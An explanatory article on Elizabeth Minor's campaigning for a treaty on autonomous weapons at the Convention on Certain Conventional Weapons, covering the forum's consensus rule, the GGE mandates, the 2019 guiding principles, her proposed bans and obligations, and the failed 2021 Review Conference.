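# Elizabeth Minor's advocacy on autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

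## Elizabeth Minor and the Geneva forum on autonomous weapons

Elizabeth Minor is a policy specialist who has argued, for two campaigning organisations, that states should agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapons system uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, without a person choosing the specific target, time and place. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. They have not yet started negotiating rules. Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations in November 2026 and the parties agreed instead to continue talks until 2028.

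Minor was for some years an advisor at Article 36, a small British non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, she joined that coalition, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, in August 2025, and by August 2026 she was its head of policy. The host of SafeGround's *Diplomatic Processes on Killer Robots*, an Australian podcast recorded in 2020, had already introduced her as a member of the coalition's steering committee, though the committee is made up of twelve organisations and the seat is strictly Article 36's.

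### Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots

Article 36 takes its name from a clause of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The clause requires a state that brings a new weapon or method of warfare into service to check whether international law forbids its use. Minor said in the SafeGround interview that the group chose the name because campaigners end up doing much of the scrutiny that states should do themselves. She did not think the clause was an adequate safeguard against autonomous weapons. States conduct their reviews largely in secret and to varying standards, and the Protocol does not require states outside it to conduct any.

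Stop Killer Robots is much larger, with more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries. It formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the next year. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. By April 2023 the coordinator was Richard Moyes, who was also managing director of Article 36. Because the two groups overlap so much, it is often hard to separate Article 36's position from the coalition's, and when Minor says "we" she can mean either.

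### The Convention and its meetings

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text covers procedures such as joining and amending the treaty, and the restrictions on weapons are in protocols attached to it. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a web page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five protocols so far. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

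Under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols, and only the ones it accepts bind it. A government that disliked a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, could therefore stay out of it. The dispute in Geneva is about whether such a government can also stop other states from writing one there.

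The parties meet every year to decide the coming year's work. This can be a formality. The 2025 meeting set the dates of all the 2026 sessions in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. About every five years, the parties hold a larger meeting, the Review Conference, to review the treaty and set the work of the next period. The 1980 text let any party request a review if ten years passed without a conference. The shorter interval originated with the first Review Conference, in 1995–96, and the parties have kept to it since, meeting in 2001, 2006, 2011, 2016, 2021 and 2026.

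A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. Minor explained in 2020 that the "experts" are the diplomats already posted to Geneva and colleagues from their capitals, perhaps with some military officers, lawyers or technical specialists. Any party may take part, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that other states may attend as observers. The GGE can only make recommendations. The parties decide at a yearly meeting or a Review Conference whether to start negotiating a treaty.

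Campaign groups also come as observers, with fewer rights than states or the Red Cross. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), they may attend public meetings, circulate papers on subjects they know well, and ask for the official documents. They may speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves, but they have no part in decisions. Working groups normally meet in private, and the conference can also close its other meetings, for instance to negotiate a proposal. These rules seem to have changed little. The rule numbers cited by the 2016 conference match the 2006 draft, and the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* had the 2016 rules on its September 2026 agenda to be confirmed again.

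The parties sometimes exclude civil society. Reaching Critical Will reported that in 2023 they kept it out of the talks on the GGE's new mandate. A year later Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally, as Varella described in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Someone in Minor's position can address a meeting only when the parties allow it, and she has to persuade a government to make any proposal she wants considered.

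### From human rights reports to the expert group

The issue of autonomous weapons reached the CCW through the UN's human rights system. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for urgent attention to the legal, ethical and moral implications of robotic technology, especially in war. Governments did little in response for three years. Then Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, wrote a report that examined at length whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill and when. He concluded that such systems needed controls and that the problem went beyond existing legal standards. States debated the report at the Human Rights Council in 2013, their first formal exchange on the question. The General Assembly discussed it the same year, and at the end of 2013 the CCW parties, partly on France's initiative, agreed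 to begin work in Geneva.

Minor gave this history in the SafeGround interview and offered a reason for choosing the CCW. Its members include all the states that consider themselves major military powers, which, she said, "is meant to be an advantage". The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* adds a less flattering reason. A single state can block a mandate or a decision at the CCW, whereas the General Assembly decides by majority, and this clearly mattered to governments when they picked the forum. If so, some of them had accepted the risk of the later deadlock from the start, or even wanted it.

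Three informal meetings of experts followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Just Security, they consisted mostly of presentations by outside specialists, whereas a group of governmental experts (GGE) would hold formal sessions in which the states themselves did the talking. The 2016 meeting recommended creating a GGE, and the Review Conference agreed that December. Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the group ten days in 2017, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair. Two sessions were planned, the first in April if the money arrived by 1 March and otherwise in August. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists only one session that year, the group's first, from 13 to 17 November.

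Minor's 2020 account has these dates right. In a 2021 Article 36 podcast, she mistakenly said that the GGE had been meeting since 2015, when the informal meetings were still going on.

### Where the consensus rule comes from

Consensus at the CCW means that a decision passes only if no party objects. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) notes that one country can therefore block a proposal. Minor has complained since at least 2020 that this amounts to a veto in practice. The rule is hard to find in writing, and the word "consensus" does not occur in the 1980 Convention.

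The relevant provision is Article 8, and it treats a new protocol in two steps:

- Any party may propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, and at least eighteen parties, the Secretary-General must convene one and invite every state, including those outside the treaty. With 128 parties, a majority is 65.
- The conference "may agree" on the protocol, which states then adopt "in the same manner as this Convention".

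So a majority is enough to open a conference. The rule for concluding one is less clear, because the second phrase refers to the procedure of 1980 without naming it. A government that wants to keep its veto can argue that the phrase preserves the consensus rule from that time, and one that wants a vote can answer that nothing in Article 8 requires unanimity.

The rules of procedure don't settle whether the conference may decide by vote. The 2006 draft's whole chapter on decision-making is one circular sentence, Rule 34, under which the conference takes decisions in accordance with Article 8. The closest thing to a written source for a consensus requirement is a statement that Les Luck of Australia, president of the 2001 Review Conference, made when the parties adopted their rules. According to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), Luck affirmed, with regard to Rule 34, that the parties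 had always "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never taken a decision by vote. This description of past practice carries weight as evidence of a settled custom, but it does not forbid a vote.

The GGE, by contrast, has to work by consensus. When the parties renewed its mandate in November 2017, they specified that it would do its work and adopt its report by consensus, wording reproduced in the group's 2018 report, published by the United Nations. The mandate under which the group worked until 2026 contains the same sentence (United Nations, 2025). Even the informal meeting of April 2016 could make recommendations only by consensus, according to the mandate published by UNODA.

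The consensus rule is therefore customary for the conferences and written for the GGE. Inside the GGE, a majority has no way around an objector. At a Review Conference it could in principle call a vote, though that would break with the practice Luck described and the losing side would surely contest the result. It could also use the first step of Article 8. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this in case consensus failed, but did not discuss how the resulting conference would adopt its text.

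### Discussion mandates and negotiating mandates

A mandate is the agreed wording that defines what the GGE may do. A discussion mandate allows states to exchange views, compare proposals and recommend further work, while a negotiating mandate allows them to draft a treaty. A treaty or protocol would be a legally binding instrument, which obliges the states that join it, unlike a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

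The CCW parties have moved from the weakest kind of discussion mandate towards negotiation. In 2013 they agreed only to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised. The GGE's first mandate, which took its wording from the April 2016 meeting, went a little further by asking the group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" (Reaching Critical Will, *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, 2016). Human Rights Watch (2016), which wanted a sixth protocol banning the weapons in advance, singled out "options" as the weakest part. It told the delegates that everyone already knew what the options were and that they could put them on paper "in an hour or two".

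Later mandates were more demanding. From 2019 the GGE had to seek recommendations on the "normative and operational framework". Minor explained in 2020 that this phrase was loose enough to lead to a treaty, a political commitment or a compendium of good military practice. The 2023 mandate, the hardest to classify, required the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States could now write text that read like treaty provisions, while any of them could still deny that they were writing a treaty.

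Because a mandate needs consensus, a government that opposes a treaty can refuse the word "negotiate" without having to win the argument about what the treaty should contain. In the 2021 podcast, Minor distinguished between a mandate for a legally binding instrument, which Article 36 wanted, a general mandate to negotiate something unspecified, and a mandate for more discussion. Such distinctions also explain why news outlets could describe the November 2026 decision so differently. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) and Stanciuc's article, with its headline about the UN putting off the rules, report the same outcome.

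### Whose opinion the sources record

Minor has made most of her statements about autonomous weapons on behalf of an employer or a coalition. The interviews come closest to her own opinion, since she was answering questions without an agreed text. In 2020, she said "I think" before suggesting that the United States resists the word "control" because it has so much interest in these weapons. But she switches between "I" and "we" even in the interviews, and the transcripts are rough (SafeGround's misspells the names of both special rapporteurs), so her exact words deserve some caution.

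Remarks from the 2021 podcast need more careful attribution because Moyes does most of the talking. He compared the obstructive states to children at the back of a classroom throwing pencils and erasers, and Minor asked who the teacher was.

Minor submitted *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023. She signed it alone but wrote as "we", meaning Article 36, and drew several of its central ideas from papers by Moyes. It is good evidence of what she was prepared to defend under her own name, but weaker evidence of what she would have written independently. The same is true of any statement she delivers in the conference room on behalf of Article 36 or the coalition. A letter to the British government by Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) is an even weaker guide to her personal views, because she was one of five people who signed it for the steering committee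 of the coalition's UK branch.

The August 2026 briefing paper from the Stop Killer Robots coalition names no author, but lists Minor and her title at the foot as the contact. As head of policy, she presumably contributed a lot to it, but the position it sets out is the coalition's.

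## 2018 to 2020: the guiding principles and the treaty she wanted instead

The GGE met for a week each in April and August 2018 and drafted ten "possible guiding principles" on autonomous weapons. UNA-UK, a British member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, reported in *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* that the delegates approved the August report at 1.15 in the morning on an unofficial sixth day. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had opposed any work aimed at a treaty, a political declaration or any other new measure.

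In 2019 the group met for seven official days and three informal ones. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the group stopped calling the guiding principles "possible" and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. Most states preferred the term "human control", but the United States insisted on removing it as a stand-alone term from the group's 2019 report, which used "human-machine interaction" as the general term instead. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles that November.

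### What the parties endorsed

The principles run from (a) to (k). The first four deal with law and responsibility:

- International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies fully to these weapons (a).
- Humans stay responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to machines (b).
- Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use is lawful, and how much of it a weapon needs depends partly on the operational context (c).
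- States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command (d).

Principles (e) to (g) are about developing weapons. States must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal, consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorist groups, and assess and reduce risks generally. States should also consider how the technology might help to uphold the law (h), avoid describing it as if it were human (i), and not hamper peaceful uses (j). The last principle is that the CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k). None of the eleven principles prohibits a particular weapon, target or use.

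The parties also gave the GGE a mandate for 2020 and 2021 to make consensus recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons. Russia resisted the word "development", arguing that only the 2021 Review Conference could change the mandate, but the parties included it. Russia wanted 20 days of meetings over the two years and almost everyone else wanted 30, so the parties settled on ten in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already criticised the phrase "normative and operational framework" as vague that August, in its *Statement to CCW GGE meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019).

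### Minor's view and Moyes's commentary

Minor told SafeGround in 2020 that states had meant the principles as a starting point for discussion. She was unimpressed that they had needed to affirm that the law applied, which "you'd hope wouldn't have to be stated". She found the line on accountability useful because it showed consensus against programming international law into algorithms, an idea that had excited some people earlier in the debate. She thought the idea misunderstood both the technology and the law, which she saw as a human process.

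Moyes had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph a year earlier, in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). He agreed with her on both points. He wrote that principle (a) rebutted an argument no state had ever made, that humanitarian law did not apply. He thought (b) useful, partly because campaigners themselves kept making the mistake it corrects. By arguing that a machine could never apply the rule on proportionality, they implied that applying it was the machine's job.

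Moyes was more interested in what the states had left out. Human rights law appears nowhere in the principles, though it is fundamental when weapons are used outside the conduct of hostilities, such as a sentry gun on a peaceful border. The omission can hardly have been an oversight, because the United States and Russia had both objected in August 2018 to text saying that human rights law should guide the work, according to a campaigner's report that UNA-UK relayed. Some of the principles refer to "applicable international law", which is broad enough to include human rights law. Moyes acknowledged this for principle (d), but thought the added words "in the framework of the CCW" sidelined human rights law again.

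Moyes also objected to (h), the idea that new weapons technology could help in "upholding compliance" with the law, which the United States had been the main state to promote. He pointed out that a commander can always comply already, by calling off the attack. The states promoting (h) did not admit to any problem of compliance, so it was unclear what the technology was supposed to solve. He also doubted that a treaty would accidentally ban civilian sensors and computers, the worry behind (j), since the ban on blinding lasers had not had that kind of effect.

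France and Germany valued the principles more highly. They led the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of governments that issued a declaration with the eleven principles attached and called on states to apply them worldwide and expand them. Wareham and Kantack (2020) record in *Report on Activities* that foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed the declaration on 26 September 2019, the first time so many senior figures had acknowledged the issue. France and Germany hoped to use the principles as the basis for a political declaration, and perhaps later a code of conduct.

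Their case has some merit. Russia and the United States had accepted in writing that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw a consensus by 2019 that autonomy in weapons could not be unlimited. Moyes complained that France and Germany could now say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, although the text was the same. Brazil, by contrast, proposed in an August 2020 working paper to develop principles (c) and (d), on human-machine interaction and accountability, into a binding CCW protocol. That fits Minor's view of the principles as a starting point, and the disagreement was about whether anything would follow.

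### A treaty in two parts

Minor set out the treaty she wanted in the SafeGround interview and in a chapter she wrote with Moyes for *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), published by FUNAG, a foundation linked to Brazil's foreign ministry. The chapter grew out of her talk at the seminar in February 2020 and drew on three Article 36 papers from 2019, two by Moyes and one by their colleague Maya Brehm.

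Her colleagues had also done the speaking in Geneva, and there seems to be no record of a statement that Minor delivered herself in 2018 or 2019. *Drawing a line* (2018) is her web post of an Article 36 statement that Brehm read out in April 2018. A man spoke for the group that August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Moyes spoke for it in November, and Article 36's *Preventing civilian suffering and developing norms on weapons* (2018) contains the text. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) has no entry for Article 36. Minor attended the November 2019 meeting as a delegate. The earliest statement she is known to have delivered herself was on 25 September 2020, when she told the GGE by remote link that states' own contributions already contained many elements of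 such a treaty (Article 36, 2020).

The treaty would cover every system that, after a person activates it, processes sensor data and applies force on that basis. This includes landmines and missile defences as well as weapons that nobody has built yet. The treaty would ban two groups of these systems and regulate the rest.

One ban would cover systems that target people. Minor's main reason is human dignity. She argues that a machine that fires because its sensors indicate a person treats that person as an object. Brehm's *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) also warns that if an army clears an area so that an autonomous weapon can operate there, anyone still inside may have to show that they are not a target, whereas the law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Minor and Moyes also imagine a biometric weapon that is wrong in 10% of its matches. Its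 user would know in advance that about one in ten of the people it killed would be the wrong person, and Minor and Moyes consider this morally different from unintended harm to bystanders.

Better sensors would weaken the argument about errors but not the one about dignity. The dignity argument has a different problem, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews. If the wrong is letting a sensor trigger someone's death, it is not obvious why being inside a tank should matter. Brehm accepted that many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, and said only that such weapons might be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody had yet defined.

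The other ban would cover systems that people cannot meaningfully control, for instance because machine learning has produced targeting criteria that nobody can interpret. Minor wanted users to know what the weapon would do, but did not ask that they understand its programming.

For everything else, states would have positive obligations to restrict the time and space in which a system operates, limit the types of target it may attack, and keep the use of force close enough to the commander's legal decision for that decision to be meaningful. The coalition also wanted a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Minor conceded that this approach was more complicated than a single prohibition, but thought it unavoidable because the same technologies can be combined in so many ways.

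### Target profiles and what a user can know

The reasoning behind these obligations depends on the target profile, the pattern of sensor data that makes a weapon apply force. A profile is only a stand-in for what the user wants to hit. Minor and Moyes use "remainder objects" for the other things that match it, and her slides from Rio give four examples:

| Weapon | Intended target | Profile | Remainder objects |
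| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mine | Soldier | Weight above about 10 kg | Civilians, many animals, most vehicles |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Military vehicle | Weight above about 150 kg | Many other vehicles |
| Ship's missile defence | Incoming missile | Radar signature, speed and heading | Some other aircraft |
| Sensor-fuzed munition | Military vehicle | Pattern of heat and shape | Other vehicles and heat sources |

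The user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Minor and Moyes argue that this uncertainty grows with the area, the time the weapon is active and the number of remainder objects.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.05 objects per square kilometre match the profile. The expected number of matches is the density multiplied by the area, so it is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for a weapon searching 100 square kilometres and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for one searching 4. If the objects are scattered independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one match is about 18% in the smaller search (1 − e^−0.2) and more than 99% in the larger one.

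Leaving a weapon active for longer can undo much of the benefit of a smaller area. If new matching objects drive into that area at a rate of 0.1 an hour, a ten-minute search adds less than 0.02 to the expected number, but a whole day adds 2.4, which cancels half the benefit.

Limits on target type can lower the proportion of matching objects that are civilian. If four in five matches are civilian lorries, shrinking the area puts fewer lorries at risk, but four in five matches will still be lorries. To change that proportion, the user needs a narrower target profile or a place where lorries are rare.

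Even with all three limits, the user has only an average and doesn't know which object the weapon will hit or who will be standing next to it. Vehicles bunch together on roads, and a column of refugees can change the density within an hour. The calculation also depends on an estimate of density, which nobody can make without knowing what matches the profile. This seems to me the best argument for the ban on systems with opaque profiles, since the user can infer much less from limits on area and time when the profile is opaque.

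Existing munitions search much smaller areas. According to her Rio slides, the two submunitions of a BONUS artillery shell search about 32,000 square metres, or 0.032 square kilometres, and the 40 submunitions of a CBU-97 bomb cover at least 61,000 square metres. The bomb covers not quite twice the shell's area but can make twenty times as many strikes, so Minor and Moyes count the number of strikes as a separate source of uncertainty. They also ask how far apart a group of fighting vehicles can spread before it stops being a single target. A commander who approves one attack on vehicles scattered across a town has in effect approved several, without judging the danger to civilians in each place.

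### Objections and replies

According to Minor's interviewer, Matilda Byrne, Australia held that it was premature to support a ban without a definition of the weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer notes that some parties still treated a shared definition as a prerequisite. States meant very different things by the term autonomous weapons. Russia wanted to discuss only future systems with advanced artificial intelligence, while other states included weapons already in service. Minor answered that no definition exists "out there" for diplomats to find. Deciding what to ban and what to regulate is part of negotiating a treaty, and demanding that states settle it beforehand can be a way of using up time.

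I think she is right about the order of work, but a broad scope only postpones the difficulty of specifying which systems nobody can meaningfully control. Governments that own missile defences also have a reason to be wary of talks that cover those systems, even if the treaty would regulate them rather than ban them.

A second dispute was over when in a weapon's life people should exercise control. Australia had presented the GGE with a "system of control" covering design, training and use, and principle (b) itself refers to the "entire life cycle". Minor agreed that designers should build weapons that people can control. But under the law, a commander is expected to judge a particular attack, and she objected to moving that judgement back to the programming stage, when nobody can know the circumstances. Some delegations at the GGE argued similarly that human judgement must be reasonably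 close in time to an attack to remain valid. Others noted that many existing weapons allow no supervision once launched (the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019)). A user can still limit the area and duration of such a weapon's operation before launch, which makes this less of a problem for her argument, though she and Moyes also wanted a "potential for timely intervention".

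The United States objected to the idea of human control. Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer who spoke on the same panel in Rio, argued that delegations could not agree on what the term meant, and that control was only a means to the end of having a weapon carry out its user's intention. She gave the example of an American system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns it to the pilot, who briefly loses control but survives. By contrast, an operator who presses a button whenever a computer recommends doing so has control but exercises no judgement.

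The second example is a good one, but it counts against a bare requirement of control more than against Minor's version, which requires the user to understand the weapon and its surroundings. Wall's own list of sensible precautions included limits on area and target type, in the form of geographic boundaries and sensors tuned to specifically military signals. Wall and Minor largely agreed on what a careful army should do, but disagreed about whether a treaty should oblige every army to do it.

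National weapons reviews were another proposed answer. Minor objected that the reviews were secret and their standards uneven, that reviewers may ask only whether a weapon would always break the law, and that tests cannot reproduce every situation in which an army might use the weapon. She allowed that a review might catch the least controllable systems, "but maybe not always". Austria argued at the GGE that reviews do not produce an international standard because each state conducts them at its own discretion. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted more openness about reviews, which would help with the secrecy but would not answer Austria's objection.

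Many states also liked technical safeguards, such as remote recall, self-destruction or a way to abort a mission. Minor supported these as part of the answer. A timer that disables a weapon after ten minutes can enforce a limit on duration, for example, but somebody still has to judge whether ten minutes is acceptable in that place. She worried that states would discuss the devices and neglect the people using them. She drew a comparison with the earlier debate on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, in which some states proposed lower failure rates and self-destruct mechanisms as an alternative to a ban. Campaigners in that debate could point to the suffering that unexploded bomblets had caused. Minor offered no comparable record of harm from autonomous weapons in 2020, and her case rested much more on what such weapons might do.

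## 2021: the failed Review Conference and her case against consensus

In an Article 36 podcast recorded in late 2021, before the GGE's last session of the year, Minor said that the organisation wanted the coming Review Conference to agree a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. She thought the most likely result was "a further mandate to discuss stuff", because a range of states wanted to block anything else. She also predicted recriminations over who had spoiled proposals that perhaps could never have won consensus. In her view, another discussion mandate would not make the CCW's work a failure, but governments and campaigners who wanted a treaty would have to take the conversation to other formats.

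### The Belgian chair's paper

The GGE met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year. UNODA lists three sessions, the last from 2 to 8 December. The chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, based the talks on his own draft. According to Bruun's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the chair hoped the Review Conference would adopt a political declaration drawn from the draft and give the GGE a mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

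Like Minor, Pecsteen proposed to ban some weapons and regulate the rest, but he followed a French and German proposal in separating "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons and banning only the first group. Moyes complained in the podcast that this group consisted of weapons designed to operate outside any human command, which nobody would want to build. He said the ban would catch only machines that "got up halfway through the production process and walked off". The draft also had nothing on systems that target people. Moyes liked some of the material on positive obligations, but he saw no prospect of consensus on the paper. He guessed that it would shrink to a few bland paragraphs or survive as the chair's personal text.

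According to Bruun, India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far and wanted one based on what the group had already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that this would ignore the progress of recent years. The United States also worried that the word "instrument" in the proposed mandate suggested a treaty. Russia rejected that mandate altogether and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate.

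Pecsteen appealed unsuccessfully for "constructive ambiguity". On 8 December the group agreed on a few paragraphs, one of which recorded its lack of consensus, and it did not recommend a mandate to the Review Conference. The substance of the draft became a chair's summary, for which Pecsteen alone was responsible.

### What the Review Conference agreed

The conference ran from 13 to 17 December. Moyes said afterwards that a small group of states had settled the outcome in private over the preceding weekend. Boulanin also reports that delegations negotiated most of the new mandate informally and in private, in the next year's chapter under the same title, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. He describes the new mandate as the old one with minor adjustments.

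The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the group's mandate, which was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The GGE got ten days in 2022, though most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. It could take into account "the example of existing protocols". Because the CCW's protocols are binding, that phrase left room for a treaty proposal, but it didn't commit anyone to negotiate one. Minor read the mandate out in the January 2022 podcast and concluded that "it's just to talk about things".

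Many delegations accepted it unhappily. Acheson (2021) reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that Austria found the logic of something being better than nothing "not very convincing on this issue". Palestine argued that delay favoured weapons developers by giving them time to work before any rules existed. On the last day, sixteen states declared that governments should invoke a veto "responsibly and seldom". They included Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, as well as treaty supporters such as Austria and Mexico.

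The objections reached well beyond autonomous weapons. Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Acheson's *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* reports that the Russian delegation kept repeating "our position has not changed" on the final day. The conference dropped both a reference to the harm done by cluster munitions and a plan for three days of talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines. Moyes inferred that some states wanted to weaken international rule-making in general. If he was right, better drafting on autonomous weapons would not have saved Pecsteen's paper.

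### Who blocked it

Accounts of the failure agree on Russia but differ about the others:

- Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) also named the United States, Britain and India.
- Boulanin singled out India and Cuba as Russia's main companions in opposing the GGE's draft.
- Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, put the United States beside Russia.
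- Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) gave Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as examples of states that opposed a binding protocol.

These lists differ partly because a state can block a text without opposing a treaty. Cuba objected to most of Pecsteen's draft, yet Bruun counts it among the states in favour of a binding instrument. She also counts China among them, which is on none of the four lists. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) was therefore rather sweeping in blaming "major military powers".

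The size of the majority is also less certain than campaigners suggested. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* counted 68 states that had called for a legal instrument. The CCW had 125 parties at the time, so even if all 68 were parties, they made up just over half. Human Rights Watch wrote of a "vast majority" and cited a statement by the Non-Aligned Movement on behalf of more than 100 states. But India, a member of that movement, was one of the objectors in Geneva.

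### Her argument for going elsewhere

Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2022), in *CCW Review Conference Special Part III*, discussed the result on 25 January. Taken together with what she had told SafeGround in 2020, Minor's side of the conversation amounts to an argument in five steps:

1. In the CCW, disagreement works in practice as a veto.
2. The states that want autonomous weapons do not see rules as being in their immediate interest.
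3. More dialogue and compromise with those states will therefore not produce rules.
4. The states that are willing should make the law without them, in another forum.
5. That law will influence the states that stay out.

The events of December support the first and third steps well. Pecsteen offered an ambiguous text, a declaration before any treaty, and a ban so narrow that Moyes thought it empty, and the objectors still refused. One failed conference can't show that these governments will never change their minds, but Minor's claim was that it was a mistake to wait until they did.

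Minor said that the CCW "should be the appropriate forum", since its parties are meant to add protocols on weapons that harm people, but that "it's just not right now". She did not think the talks had been wasted. When she spoke in Rio in early 2020, the idea of combining prohibitions with positive obligations was unfamiliar to most people in the debate. Two years later, campaigners and many governments shared it.

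Bruun also found growing support for this structure during 2021, when the International Committee of the Red Cross came out for binding rules. States agreed much less about what to put in it. When the Red Cross proposed limiting autonomous weapons to military objects and excluding people as targets, Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines supported the idea, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that it was legally feasible. States that had no general objection to regulation therefore still disagreed about a ban on targeting people, which Minor considered essential on grounds of dignity.

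In the January recording, Moyes was angrier than Minor. He called it "bullshit" when Northern European diplomats praised consensus as a way of building bridges, and he described the conference as a concession of power to Russia. He thought Britain was letting international society down by not taking a side. Minor said that compromise "is not always the way" to reach an agreement that benefits everyone, and that change sometimes needs tension and pressure. As a remedy, Moyes wanted a free-standing treaty process and was sure that states would step up within twelve months, while Minor spoke only of other spaces and formats.

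Six weeks earlier, on the opening day of the Review Conference, Article 36 published *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations*, in which Moyes (2021) wrote that complaining about the CCW's working procedures was "pointless". The article is under his name alone, so it is not evidence of Minor's opinion, but it doesn't really conflict with hers. He wanted treaty supporters to spend the week making their numbers visible, which he considered more important than the outcome, and to avoid a blame game that would make partnerships harder later. Minor criticised the consensus rule to explain why states should go elsewhere, and did not propose that they work on reforming it. Despite his own advice, Moyes complained about the procedure at length in January.

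### The routes she named

In the SafeGround interview, Minor had listed three ways to make a treaty and said the choice was up to governments. They could add a sixth protocol to the CCW, negotiate through the UN General Assembly, or join a stand-alone process led by one country.

Her examples of a stand-alone process were those that produced the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, both of which began with a disappointing CCW Review Conference. According to Human Rights Watch, after the first Review Conference only tightened the existing protocol on mines, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa in October 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997, and they adopted one that September. In 2006 the third Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway announced its own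 process on the last day, and 107 states adopted the resulting convention in Dublin in May 2008.

In both processes, states could participate fully in the final negotiations only if they had first endorsed a declaration committing them to the goal. A two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance, though neither conference had to vote. These rules explain the speed of the negotiations and help explain why China and Russia were missing from both, since a government that rejected the goal could only observe. The United States took part in the landmine talks but failed to get a geographic exception into the text, and it has not joined the treaty.

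The General Assembly route is more complicated than Minor's example, the Arms Trade Treaty, suggests. The UN conferences that negotiated that treaty also worked by consensus, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text in March 2013. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority a few days later. The example still helps her case, because it shows that states can draft a treaty under a consensus rule and then adopt it by vote in the General Assembly if a few states block it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a simpler precedent. The General Assembly convened a conference that could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and the treaty passed although one state, the Netherlands, voted against it.

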